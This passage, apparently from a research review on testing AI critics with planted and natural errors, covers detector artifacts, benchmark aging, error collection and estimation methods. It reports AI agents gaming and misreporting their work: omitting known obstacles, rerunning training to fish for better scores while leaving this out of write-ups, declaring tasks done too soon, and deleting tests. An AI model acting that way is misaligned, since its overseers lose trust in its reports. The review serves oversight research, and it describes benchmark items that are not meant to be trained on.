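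In a second experiment, they added and removed negations in New York Times articles, which reversed the meaning of some statements. The detector could tell altered articles from originals only 53% of the time when each had two changes, and 65% of the time when each had six. Here the originals were unedited, so detecting the edits would have been enough to tell the articles apart. Small edits evidently don't always leave a trace that a detector can use. But the detector is from 2019, and newer models may detect more.

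Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared flawed edits with harmless ones in 133 research papers. They made 391 versions with broken reasoning, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or by shrinking a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. They made another 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, minor language mistakes, or a different layout.

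Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the original papers and the altered versions. Dycke and Gurevych measured how often the reviews discussed soundness, how positive they were and what score they gave. For all twelve reviewers, broken reasoning changed none of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did.

The control mattered because the reviews changed a great deal after any edit. For the harmless versions, the statements in the new review overlapped with those in the original by 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer. Without the harmless versions, it would have been easy to mistake some of this instability for a reaction to the flaws.

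Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their method could detect a real reaction to flaws. They built an artificial reviewer that paraphrased its review of the original paper and, for flawed versions only, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. The method clearly detected these changes on all three measures. However, the artificial reviewer mentioned every flaw, so this result doesn't show whether the method would detect a reviewer that noticed only a few.

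The control also wasn't perfectly matched. GPT-4o-mini made the flawed edits and the smaller model Phi-4 made the harmless ones, and each paper had more harmless edits than flawed ones. If the reviewers had reacted differently to the two groups, the difference might have come from the editing models. The reviewers also had to write general reviews, and a model that overlooks a flaw in a general review might find it when asked to look for errors.

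### CriticGPT's discriminators

While developing CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained discriminators, which are classifiers that predict whether a contractor tampered with a piece of code. These discriminators compare edited work with unedited work, rather than planted errors with natural ones as the two-sample test does.

The discriminators ranged in pretraining compute from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to GPT-4's own level. The small ones struggled on a test in which half the code had been tampered with, and accuracy rose smoothly with scale. To make the discriminators more accurate, McAleese and colleagues added good and bad code from other sources to the training data and chose the mixture that worked best on this test.

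The small models' failure is good evidence that the contractors left no crude trace. If the contractors had routinely left a comment or used unusual spacing, even a small model could have learned to spot the pattern. But the improvement with scale has two possible explanations. Larger models are better at analysing code, so they may find more of the bugs. They are also better at recognising style, so they may detect that one line doesn't read like the rest of ChatGPT's code.

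Testing the discriminator on the missing groups in the two-by-two table could separate these explanations. If contractors made harmless edits to some programs, a discriminator that reacts to human editing would flag those too. Researchers could also run the discriminator on unedited code with known natural bugs, which it should flag only if it detects bugs rather than edits. McAleese and colleagues had such code in their set of detected bugs, but they report neither comparison.

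McAleese and colleagues compared the discriminators with the critics on the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they could find many bugs without whatever signs the discriminator relied on. The team had hoped the discriminators would show how much a model knows about errors in code, but tentatively concluded that discriminators were a poor way to find out.

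### Changing the planter

If a detector has learned to spot traces of one model's editing, it should do worse when a different model plants the errors. For Lin and colleagues' detectors of false claims in peer reviews, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when Mistral and Llama models planted the errors instead of Qwen. The detectors therefore probably didn't rely on traces peculiar to Qwen. But the reviews without false claims were still unedited human text, so the detectors could have used any trace that all three models leave.

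*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hypothesis-only test on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' sentences shared artifacts. Changing the planter is therefore a stronger test if the new planter is a person, or if the sound examples also include model-rewritten text.

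A lower score after the change, like the one Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues found in their conversation data, is also hard to interpret, because their detector may have lost a trace it relied on or the new errors may have been harder to detect.

Xi and colleagues' results show how much planted errors can vary in difficulty alone. Their five reviewers had no special training on planted errors, so they hadn't learned to recognize any planter's traces. Yet all five found a smaller share of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found 25.0% of Gemini's errors and 15.5% of GPT-5's. The five ranked in the same order on both sets. A trained detector could be compared with untrained reviewers like these. If its detection rate falls much more than theirs when the planter changes, it probably relied on traces.

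### Asking what is wrong

Researchers can also count an error as found only if the critic's explanation names the planted flaw, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did. A critic then gets no credit for flagging the right item without identifying what is wrong with it. But a trace of planting may still have led the critic to the right line, and the same critic might not look there if the error were natural.

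The check also depends on strict grading. If a changed sentence is the only unusual thing in a document, a critic can mention it and add a vague complaint, so graders have to judge whether the complaint correctly explains why the change is harmful.

### Experiment designs with one planted flaw

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these precautions in one test. The test contains 1,858 pairs of experiment designs based on 981 machine learning papers. One design in each pair describes an experiment from one of these papers, and the other is the same text with one planted flaw. A model has to choose the sounder design.

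Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the construction. It listed the facts of a published experiment, wrote them up as a proposal, planned a flaw and then edited the proposal to include it. The flaw might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let a system train on data reserved for testing. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or roughly 20 words. Every edit changes less than 10% of the text.

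Because the same model wrote the original proposal and the edit, a general difference between human and machine style can't reveal which version was edited. Automatic checks also required each edit to depart from the paper, change the experiment that someone would actually run, and be recognisable as a flaw from the text alone. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for comments about the editing, unnatural prose or anything else that revealed which version was altered. Pairs that failed a check got one repair attempt. Sonnet may have missed some cues, but its check should at least have removed explicit comments about the editing.

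Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair, and judged the flaw real and consequential in 166. The sample included extra pairs that strong models had failed, so Ebadian and colleagues reweighted it and estimated that 86% of the full set is valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%). In most of the rejected pairs, the edit changed the method, but the reviewer considered the change a reasonable alternative or a minor concern.

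#### How well models do

Models saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random guessing would get both orders right for 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 got both right for 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 did so for 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer at least one version of 7.8% of all pairs, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately. Many models were more likely to choose the sound design when it came first.

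Choosing between two nearly identical texts is easier than a critic's usual job, because the comparison shows exactly where the edit is. Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately, from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher average score. Opus 5 was correct on 68.8% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in the direct comparison.

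#### Are the models finding flaws or edits?

The human reviews provide some evidence that the edits aren't obvious. Reviewers saw the two designs with the differences highlighted and knew that one contained a planted flaw. Before learning which one, they preferred the flawed design in 73 of the 210 pairs and couldn't decide in another 14. Any trace of planting was evidently too weak to guide them reliably, at least in this rather difficult sample.

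The rejected pairs also serve as an unplanned control, since they contain an edit but no clear flaw. A model that relied on recognising edits would do equally well on valid and rejected pairs. In a rough comparison based on the published counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were right in both orders on an average of 47% of the valid pairs in the human sample and 20% of the rejected ones. Weighting the sample to match the full test changes these figures to about 74% and 42%, although the second depends heavily on three rejected pairs that all three models got right. The gap suggests that the models respond to the flaws themselves, but it doesn't rule out some help from traces.

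Ebadian and colleagues also checked the models' reasons, but only for pairs that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. They wanted to know whether the correct answers were flukes caused by a preference for whichever design came first. Opus 4.7 compared each explanation with the description of the planted flaw. Across 19 models and 8,781 answers, 85.5% of the explanations named the changed detail and gave the right reason it was harmful. Another 14.4% named the detail but gave a different reason. The share with the right reason ranged from 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5 to 92.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 80 of the explanations that Opus had accepted and agreed with it on 73 and 79, respectively.

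This is good evidence against lucky guesses but weaker evidence about traces, because a model that recognises the edited version will usually pick the right design in both orders, and the check left those answers out. Naming the changed detail is easy when it is almost the only difference between the texts. The correct reasons are more impressive, though a model could work one out after some other cue had pointed it to the edited version.

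Another experiment used 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a deliberately planted flaw. They may have searched harder for flaws or started looking for signs of editing. They also did better when shown separate reviews of the two designs with no mention of tampering, which supports the first explanation.

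#### The risk of training on the test

Models that chose the wrong design often praised the passage containing the flaw for being specific, following common practice or openly disclosing a questionable step. In one case, a model preferred a design that leaked some of the answers into the captions because the design disclosed the leak. Planted passages may therefore have a recognisable style, with more detail and more justification than the original. At present, this style seems to mislead models more than it helps them.

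Training could reverse that. A model rewarded for choosing the originals might learn to reject whichever design is explained more carefully. Its score would rise, but it would be more likely to reject well-documented experiments and would still accept natural flaws described in plain terms. Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on the benchmark may learn surface cues from its construction instead of the reasoning it is meant to test. They ask developers not to train on it and have not released the construction pipeline.

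Pairs with harmless edits would help measure this risk. The practice example that Ebadian and colleagues gave their human reviewers already contained such an edit, a phrase about "established best practices" that sounded more rigorous but changed nothing. If a trained model consistently preferred designs without such phrases, it would have learned to spot the planter's style.

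## How errors change as generators improve

A planted set doesn't change as generators improve, so it can go out of date even if it passes every test for telltale traces. Developers work on the errors they know about, so the next generator makes fewer of them, and the errors that remain are harder to catch on average.

### An example of aging

In this invented example, a critic's recall on each kind of error is fixed, and a better generator replaces an old one:

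| Kind of error | Critic's recall | Old generator: errors per 1,000 tasks | New generator: errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | 95% | 50 | 1 |
| Faulty logic | 70% | 40 | 9 |
| Misread request | 20% | 10 | 10 |

The critic catches 77.5% of the old generator's errors, which are split 50/40/10 among three kinds, with misread requests last. The same critic catches about 46% of the new generator's errors, which are split 5/45/50. Misread requests are no more common than before, but they now make up half of the errors because the other kinds have declined. A test set with errors planted in the old proportions would still put the critic's recall at 77.5%.

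Users are better off overall, because errors that get past the critic fall from 22.5 to about 11 per 1,000 tasks. But the critic's alarms become less reliable. If it flags 5% of sound work and no task has more than one error, its precision drops from 63% to 16%.

Using a critic to train the next generator may make the critic outdated sooner. Suppose the next generator makes each kind of error only as often as the critic used to miss it, which is 2.5, 12 and 8 times per 1,000 tasks. The critic would then catch 55% of the new generator's errors.

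### From syntax errors to wrong specifications

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different ages on 110 programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The models received ordinary code with comments and tests, and had to write the formal specification and the hints that the verifier needs. Syntax errors, including type errors, caused 27% of attempts by GPT-4 (2023) to fail, but only 1% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

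These are shares of all attempts, including successful ones, so they don't show what share of the errors each type made up. Difficult programs also count for more, because a failed attempt usually led to another. But a training set with many syntax errors would clearly prepare a critic much better for GPT-4's errors than for Opus 4.5's.

The newer models also made better use of the verifier's error messages. Opus 4.5 solved 45.5% of the programs at the first attempt and 96.4% after up to nine repairs, while GPT-4 went from 17.3% to 34.5%. If a model can repair most of the errors a tool reports, a critic will mainly see errors the tool doesn't report.

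Faria and colleagues found four of these when they compared 110 final specifications, written by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with expert versions. The four differed in meaning from the expert versions but were consistent with the code. In one case, the function could return any position where a value occurs, but the generated specification required the first. The code happened to return the first, so the proof succeeded. A critic would have to compare the specification with the original request to notice the problem. Tests that were supposed to fail exposed all four.

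Newer models also added more unnecessary material. With repairs, GPT-5.2's successful solutions were 153% longer than the experts' when it used a little reasoning, compared with 3.3% for GPT-4. Part of the gap is probably because GPT-4 solved far fewer programs, presumably the easier ones. A critic trained only on small edits to tidy programs would get no practice at spotting this padding, though the padding isn't a bug.

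### Three generations of news summarisers

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer series of models. It combines nine collections of labelled summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The second group consists of early Transformers, and the third consists of models such as BART and T5, which were among the best at the time.

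The table shows the balanced accuracy of four of the nine detectors on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on sound summaries and on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Oldest models | Early Transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes-or-no verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
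| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine detectors did worse on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest, by 1.5 to 23 percentage points. QAFactEval fell from first place to fifth, while QuestEval rose from last to third. Outdated thresholds can't explain this, because Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold separately for each generation of models. The detectors' ranking on the newest summaries is uncertain, though, because when each detector had to use a single threshold for all of those summaries, QuestEval came first and SummaC-Conv dropped to 61.0%.

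About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest models, so an overall score would mostly measure how well a detector finds errors that newer models seldom make. Researchers had presented several detectors as improvements based on such overall scores, but Tang and colleagues found no similar gains on the newest summaries.

The types of error hardly changed. On CNN/Daily Mail, roughly half of the errors added information that wasn't in the article, and this share fell only slightly from the oldest models to the newest. The error types alone would have given little reason to update a test set, even though detectors got worse at finding the errors. Tang and colleagues attribute the detectors' decline to subtler errors, since the oldest models made obvious ones such as repeating themselves. The counts are also rough, because two of the collections have very different mixes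 of error types for the same BBC summaries.

Errors from newer models aren't always harder to find. Six of the eight detectors that could be compared did somewhat better on BBC summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest.

### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

If the errors of different models become more alike, one collection of errors could be used for many generators. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes of stronger models were more alike. It sorted the models into five bands by performance and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same band, which removed similarity that arises when one model is trained from another.

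Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. Natural errors from one strong model should therefore be more useful for training critics of another, but a critic from a different company would also share more of the generator's blind spots. Both conclusions are tentative because the finding comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few ways to be wrong, while a long program offers many.

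### Faults in the report instead of the work

As models take on whole projects, they also have to report what they did, and the report can be misleading even if the code is sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. According to the highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

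Suppose an agent has to add up a year's sales, can't find the file for March, and reports the total of the other eleven months as the annual figure. Every line of its code may be correct. A contractor who inserts bugs into finished programs wouldn't produce this error, and a critic that reads only the program can't find it.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more elaborate case. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training method. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups explained their methods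 in detail, although the methods had little effect. They also barely acknowledged the earlier work they relied on.

Owen and Bye say the problem with the claims about novelty was what the write-ups left out, and that the claims weren't directly untrue. Such omissions are hard to plant in the usual way. If someone deleted the sentence about reruns from an honest write-up, a critic would need the experiment logs to notice the gap. *Tampered ML* required each planted flaw to be recognisable from the text alone, which rules out this kind of omission.

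It is also debatable whether these count as natural errors, because the transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye couldn't determine how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but a critic should catch it whatever the cause.

Agents also make mistakes in how they work. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. The research agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. In the Dafny study, Faria and colleagues had to forbid the models from inserting unproved assumptions or deleting tests. A simple program can check some of these rules,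 such as a page limit, but judging whether a task is finished usually requires a reader who understands the request.

### Keeping the data current

Collecting errors from each new generator is the obvious remedy, but it gets more expensive as errors become rarer. At the 20 cents per label that Zhang, Gangal and colleagues paid, finding one natural error would cost $4 if 5% of answers were faulty and $20 if 1% were. If the reviewer must instead be a programmer who charges $60 an hour and needs 50 minutes per answer, each error costs $1,000 at the 5% rate, even if the programmer never misses one.

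New models also come out quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Keverenge mentions two other models in between. A team that needs three months to collect and check errors would always be behind the latest model. OpenAI thinks that some early testers missed last-minute improvements to GPT-6.2. If so, some of the faults they listed were out of date on the day of release.

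Planted errors are easier to renew. Having a model rewrite the current generator's answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps the surrounding text up to date but not necessarily the errors, because the planting model still determines what they are.

A small natural sample can show whether the planted mix needs to change. In the invented example, misread requests rise from 10% of errors to 50%, so a random sample of 20 errors from the new generator would contain about ten. Under the old mix, a sample of 20 would contain ten or more only about once in 140,000 tries. Smaller shifts would take larger samples to detect. The team can then plant more of the errors that have become common and base them on the natural examples, as Choi, Kaya and colleagues did for their repair model.

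The old critic is a poor tool for collecting this sample because it catches only 20% of misread requests. Misread requests would make up 22% of the errors it found in the new generator's work, when their true share is half.

Discarding the old errors would be risky because a new generator isn't better in every respect. The GPT-6.2 models omitted obstacles more often than their predecessor did, and older kinds of error could also return.

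### Can critics keep up?

The main argument against worrying about aging is that critics improve too. Developers usually build a critic on a recent model, so advances that help the generator should also help the critic. Tang and colleagues expected their detectors to improve as the underlying language models did. OpenAI twice replaced the critic that checked whether CriticGPT's training bugs were hard enough. In *RLAC*, a critic that kept training lost much less ground to its generator than a fixed one did.

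The same model can also do unreliable work and still review well. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes early tester Theo Browne, who called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst model launch ever but praised it as an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that a model's reviewing can improve even when the work it generates disappoints.

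But general improvement may not be enough. To keep its recall at 77.5% on the new generator's errors, the critic in the invented example would have to catch 55% of misread requests, up from 20%, even if it caught every other error. This would be harder if the critic shared the generator's blind spots.

Greater ability also doesn't help a critic find a fault that doesn't show in the material it receives. A critic that reads only Sol's write-up can't know about the repeated training runs, but even a weaker critic might find them if it could read the transcripts.

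## How natural errors are collected, and what each method misses

Developers need a steady supply of natural errors to keep a critic's test set current. They can run automatic checks on a model's answers, pay experts to read them, gather complaints and bug reports, or record how people respond to a critic already in use.

### Automatic checks

The easiest method is to have a model attempt many tasks and keep the answers that fail a test or end in the wrong result. Choi, Kaya and colleagues got natural bugs for their repair model this way. Nobody has to read the answers to collect them, but a failed test doesn't identify the mistake, so someone still has to locate and describe it before it can serve as a reference bug.

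A collection built by running tests or comparing final answers contains only errors that those checks can detect. A program may pass all its tests and still be insecure, and a solution may reach the right number through an invalid step. A proof usually has no final answer to compare. In *Hard2Verify*, 78.5% of the samples are open-ended in this sense.

With strong models, many of the collected "errors" may not be errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 152 questions from three physics benchmarks whose graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at those questions wrong. The physicists blamed the model for only four. In the other 148, the question or reference answer was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same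 quantity.

The audit left out questions that the model sometimes got right, so the share of real errors among all its wrong answers was probably higher. But the share of false errors grows as models improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, so that correct answers to them are marked wrong. A model that fails 30% of the other 950 produces 285 real errors and 50 false ones. A model that fails 1% of them produces about 10 real errors and the same 50 false ones, so five out of six answers marked wrong are actually correct, and a critic trained on them would learn to criticize correct answers.

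### Expert annotation

Experts can judge reasoning as well as results, but the time they need varies greatly with the material. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on it, or six minutes per answer. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its answers and Llama in about 80%, so finding each faulty answer took roughly eight minutes.

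The annotators removed only 3.8% of the cases, either because the verdict was subjective or because the answer had a fault outside the study's four categories, such as bad grammar. Most of the selection happened earlier, when Kamoi and colleagues chose the tasks. They avoided summarisation because people disagree about which content is important. They also avoided tasks that required expert knowledge or very long documents, which would have been too difficult for the annotators. The collection therefore has reliable labels but lacks errors from the kinds of work where people most need a critic's help.

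*Hard2Verify* used harder material. Three models each attempted 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, judged every step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of over 500 hours. The published scores imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error, so the work took more than three hours per faulty solution, over 20 times the figure for ReaLMistake.

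The researchers dropped about 40 of the 240 solutions before annotation because of undesirable qualities, such as being written in a few long, dense steps. Errors are harder to spot in dense arguments, so this probably removed some hard-to-find errors. ProcessBench probably lost some too, because it left out solutions on which its annotators couldn't agree.

Omissions are hard to record even when annotators notice them. If a proof overlooks a case, it contains no sentence about that case to mark as wrong. *Hard2Verify* instructed annotators to mark either the proof's conclusion or the step stating the incomplete intermediate result. A critic that correctly objects to the earlier step where the proof divided the problem into cases would then get no credit for locating the error.

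### Complaints, bug reports and later fixes

Raters and users find errors while doing other work, so their complaints take little extra effort to collect. They complain about what they notice, such as a crash or a missing feature. They may not complain about a false statement in fluent prose, because they would have to know the truth already to notice it.

If a complaint leads to a fix, the software's history contains a record of both. *PROBE* used 18 months of such records from 20 projects. It started with 13,254 commits (recorded changes to the code), of which 4,296 fixed at least one bug. After removing duplicates, bugs introduced too late and bugs it couldn't trace back to the original code, it had 2,457 bugs. Twelve of 100 failed a manual check, so even this filtered set contains some false errors.

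The 18-month list also leaves out bugs that maintainers would fix later. From the rate of repairs, the researchers estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the original bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten, so the list contains between a quarter and a half of the bugs they would eventually fix.

The bugs that maintainers fixed differed in kind from those that AI reviewers reported. Missing handling for a variant of input that the software was supposed to support made up about 18% of the maintainers' fixes and 8% of the AI findings. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 10% of the fixes and 19% of the AI findings. A panel of models judged 84% of the AI findings outside the maintainers' list to be real bugs, and human graders mostly agreed. A slightly wrong calculation may attract less attention than an input that the program rejects.

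Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, compared bugs that human reviewers pointed out before a change was merged into the software with bugs from reports filed afterwards. Of 8,639 sampled review discussions that had already passed simple filters, only 865 contained a usable bug. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the merge and 64.2% of those found after it, counting only its top five comments.

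Bugs that human reviewers had missed were apparently harder for the AI reviewer too, but the researchers assembled the two groups differently, which may explain part of the gap. Bugs that nobody has reported could be harder still. The researchers also discarded reports that consisted only of a screenshot or a single line, which probably removed many visual faults.

Requiring a bug to be reproducible removes many more. Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBUG-SMITH*, collected bugs in the software that connects language models to tools, memory and other services. These are faults in ordinary code around a model, not in the model's answers, but the collection method would work for other software. It has three stages:

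1. Find popular agent projects and select reported issues with a merged fix that changed at least 20 lines.
2. Build an environment in which the old version of the software runs.
3. Write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

With the most successful of three models, the system reproduced 63 of 225 issues, or 28%. Each attempt cost $2.44, so each reproduced bug cost about $8.70. A manual check found the tests sound for 74 of the 75 bugs reproduced by any of the three models.

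In 128 of the 162 failed attempts with that model, the only problem was the environment, such as a package that wouldn't install, so bugs in software with complicated dependencies are likely to be underrepresented. The 20-line minimum also excludes bugs fixed by replacing one wrong operator, which are the kind that mutants imitate. But Cheng and colleagues avoided one other bias by writing their own tests, since developers had supplied a test with fewer than half of the fixes.

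### Feedback from deployed reviewers

A critic in daily use produces a continuous record of which comments people act on. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The errors come from current work, and the person judging each comment usually knows the code.

However, this record covers only errors that the reviewer reported. OpenAI accepted lower recall so that developers would trust the comments. Under its formula, a comment is worth making if the expected saving from a correct warning exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. Suspicions that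 are 30% likely to be right would be withheld, so the real errors among them would never enter the record. Many of those errors are probably subtle. Developers could recover some by having people check a random sample of the withheld comments.

An author's response is also an imperfect label. Some authors may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, and others may dismiss a correct comment because it looks wrong at first. Several correct comments looked wrong to Trębacz at first. In her talk, she warned that relying on such measurements could bias the team towards what it can measure and away from the worst possible failures.

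She also said that some developers had begun to rely on the reviewer. If they check less carefully themselves, they will find fewer of the bugs it misses, and its record will look better even though oversight has worsened. OpenAI watches for this by counting how often merged code later needs a fix. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer such fixes, which is encouraging, but this count also includes only bugs that somebody noticed.

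### Errors that escape every method

In the earlier example, an agent reports eleven months of sales as the annual figure because the March file is missing. Its program runs and passes its tests. An expert who reads only the report can't see the omission, and managers don't complain because the total looks plausible. A deployed critic detects a possible problem, but its confidence is below the threshold for commenting. None of the collections described above would include this error.

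A critic would be most valuable for errors like this, because tests and people already catch many of the others.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

When two people review the same work independently, we can sometimes estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose Anna finds 60 errors, Ben finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Anna found 30 of the 50 errors Ben found, which suggests that her recall is 60%. If so, her 60 errors are 60% of the total, and there are 100 altogether. The two lists contain 80 different errors, leaving an estimated 20 that neither person found.

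*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) derives the same result for literature searches:

missed by both = (found only by Anna × found only by Ben) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 30 = 20

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Its estimates are quite uncertain with samples this small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used it to estimate how many relevant markets two searches had missed, and gives a slightly corrected formula with a margin of error. For Anna and Ben, that formula puts the total at about 99 errors, with a 95% interval from 84 to 115, so they may have missed anywhere from 4 to 35.

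The calculation assumes that Anna is no more likely to find an error if Ben has found it. If they tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. For example, if the work also contained 40 errors that neither of them could recognise, their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 missed errors when the true number is 60.

Differences in difficulty cause the same problem even when the reviewers have no complete blind spot. Suppose there are 50 easy errors that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that each catches 20% of the time. Each reviewer would find about 55 errors, with 42 or 43 in common. The formula would give an estimated total of 71, which implies that the reviewers missed about 4 errors, when they actually missed more than 30.

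*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that can allow for such differences, letting bugs vary in difficulty, reviewers vary in skill, or both. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors. But no model can use overlap to count errors that none of the reviewers could find.

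*PROBE* indicates how far off an estimate based on AI reviewers could be. One run of the model GPT-5.6 Luna reported about 2,774 bugs on average, and 57% of a run's findings also appeared in another run. If two runs are treated as independent reviewers, each found 57% of all the bugs, so the total would be about 4,900. But a run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, so using the maintainers as the second reviewer gives a total of about 36,000. That figure is probably too high, because maintainers and models tend to find different kinds of bug and some of the model's findings are false alarms. Still, the sevenfold difference shows that two runs of one model are a poor substitute for two independent reviewers.

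Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It seems better to choose reviewers who work in different ways, such as one who reads the code and another who uses the software. Maintainers more often fixed bugs that appear only in a particular environment or that someone has to look at the output to notice, and a model reading code can easily miss these.

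A related method uses repeated reports by users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that the next encounter involves an unseen bug by dividing the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 40 bugs came up only once in 1,000 encounters, that chance is about 4% or slightly less. The method works only if users recognise a bug when they meet one, so it misses errors that look plausible.

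### Combining planted and natural errors

The simplest way to combine the two is to train on planted errors and test on natural ones. Developers have to avoid using the test set for any earlier decision, including the choice of planting method, because they could otherwise gradually fit the planted errors to it. A team with 300 natural errors might use 100 to guide the planting and reserve the other 200 for testing.

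It also helps to report recall separately for natural errors found through failed tests, expert annotation and user reports. If a critic has lower recall on all three than on planted errors, the bias of a single collection method probably doesn't explain the gap.

Planted errors can also measure how well annotators find natural ones. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports. Some of the hidden claims were made by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or attributing a claim to the wrong source.

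If specialists caught 16 of 20 planted errors and also found 40 natural errors, their recall on the planted errors would be 80%. Assuming the same recall for natural errors, there would be about 50 natural errors in total. But if the natural errors were harder to catch and the specialists found only half of them, the total would be 80. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted errors match the natural ones in difficulty.

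### How many natural errors a test needs

Suppose a critic catches 90% of 2,000 planted errors, and its developers want to know whether its recall on natural errors is lower. They want an 80% chance of detecting a true drop to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of natural errors they need, n, comes from this equation:

0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / n = (0.9 − 0.8)² / 7.85

The left side is the sampling variance of the difference in recall, and 7.85 is the constant for this significance level and chance of detection. Solving for n gives about 130. Smaller gaps take many more errors to detect:

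| True recall on natural errors | Gap from planted errors | Natural errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 42 |
| 80% | 10 points | 130 |
| 85% | 5 points | 466 |

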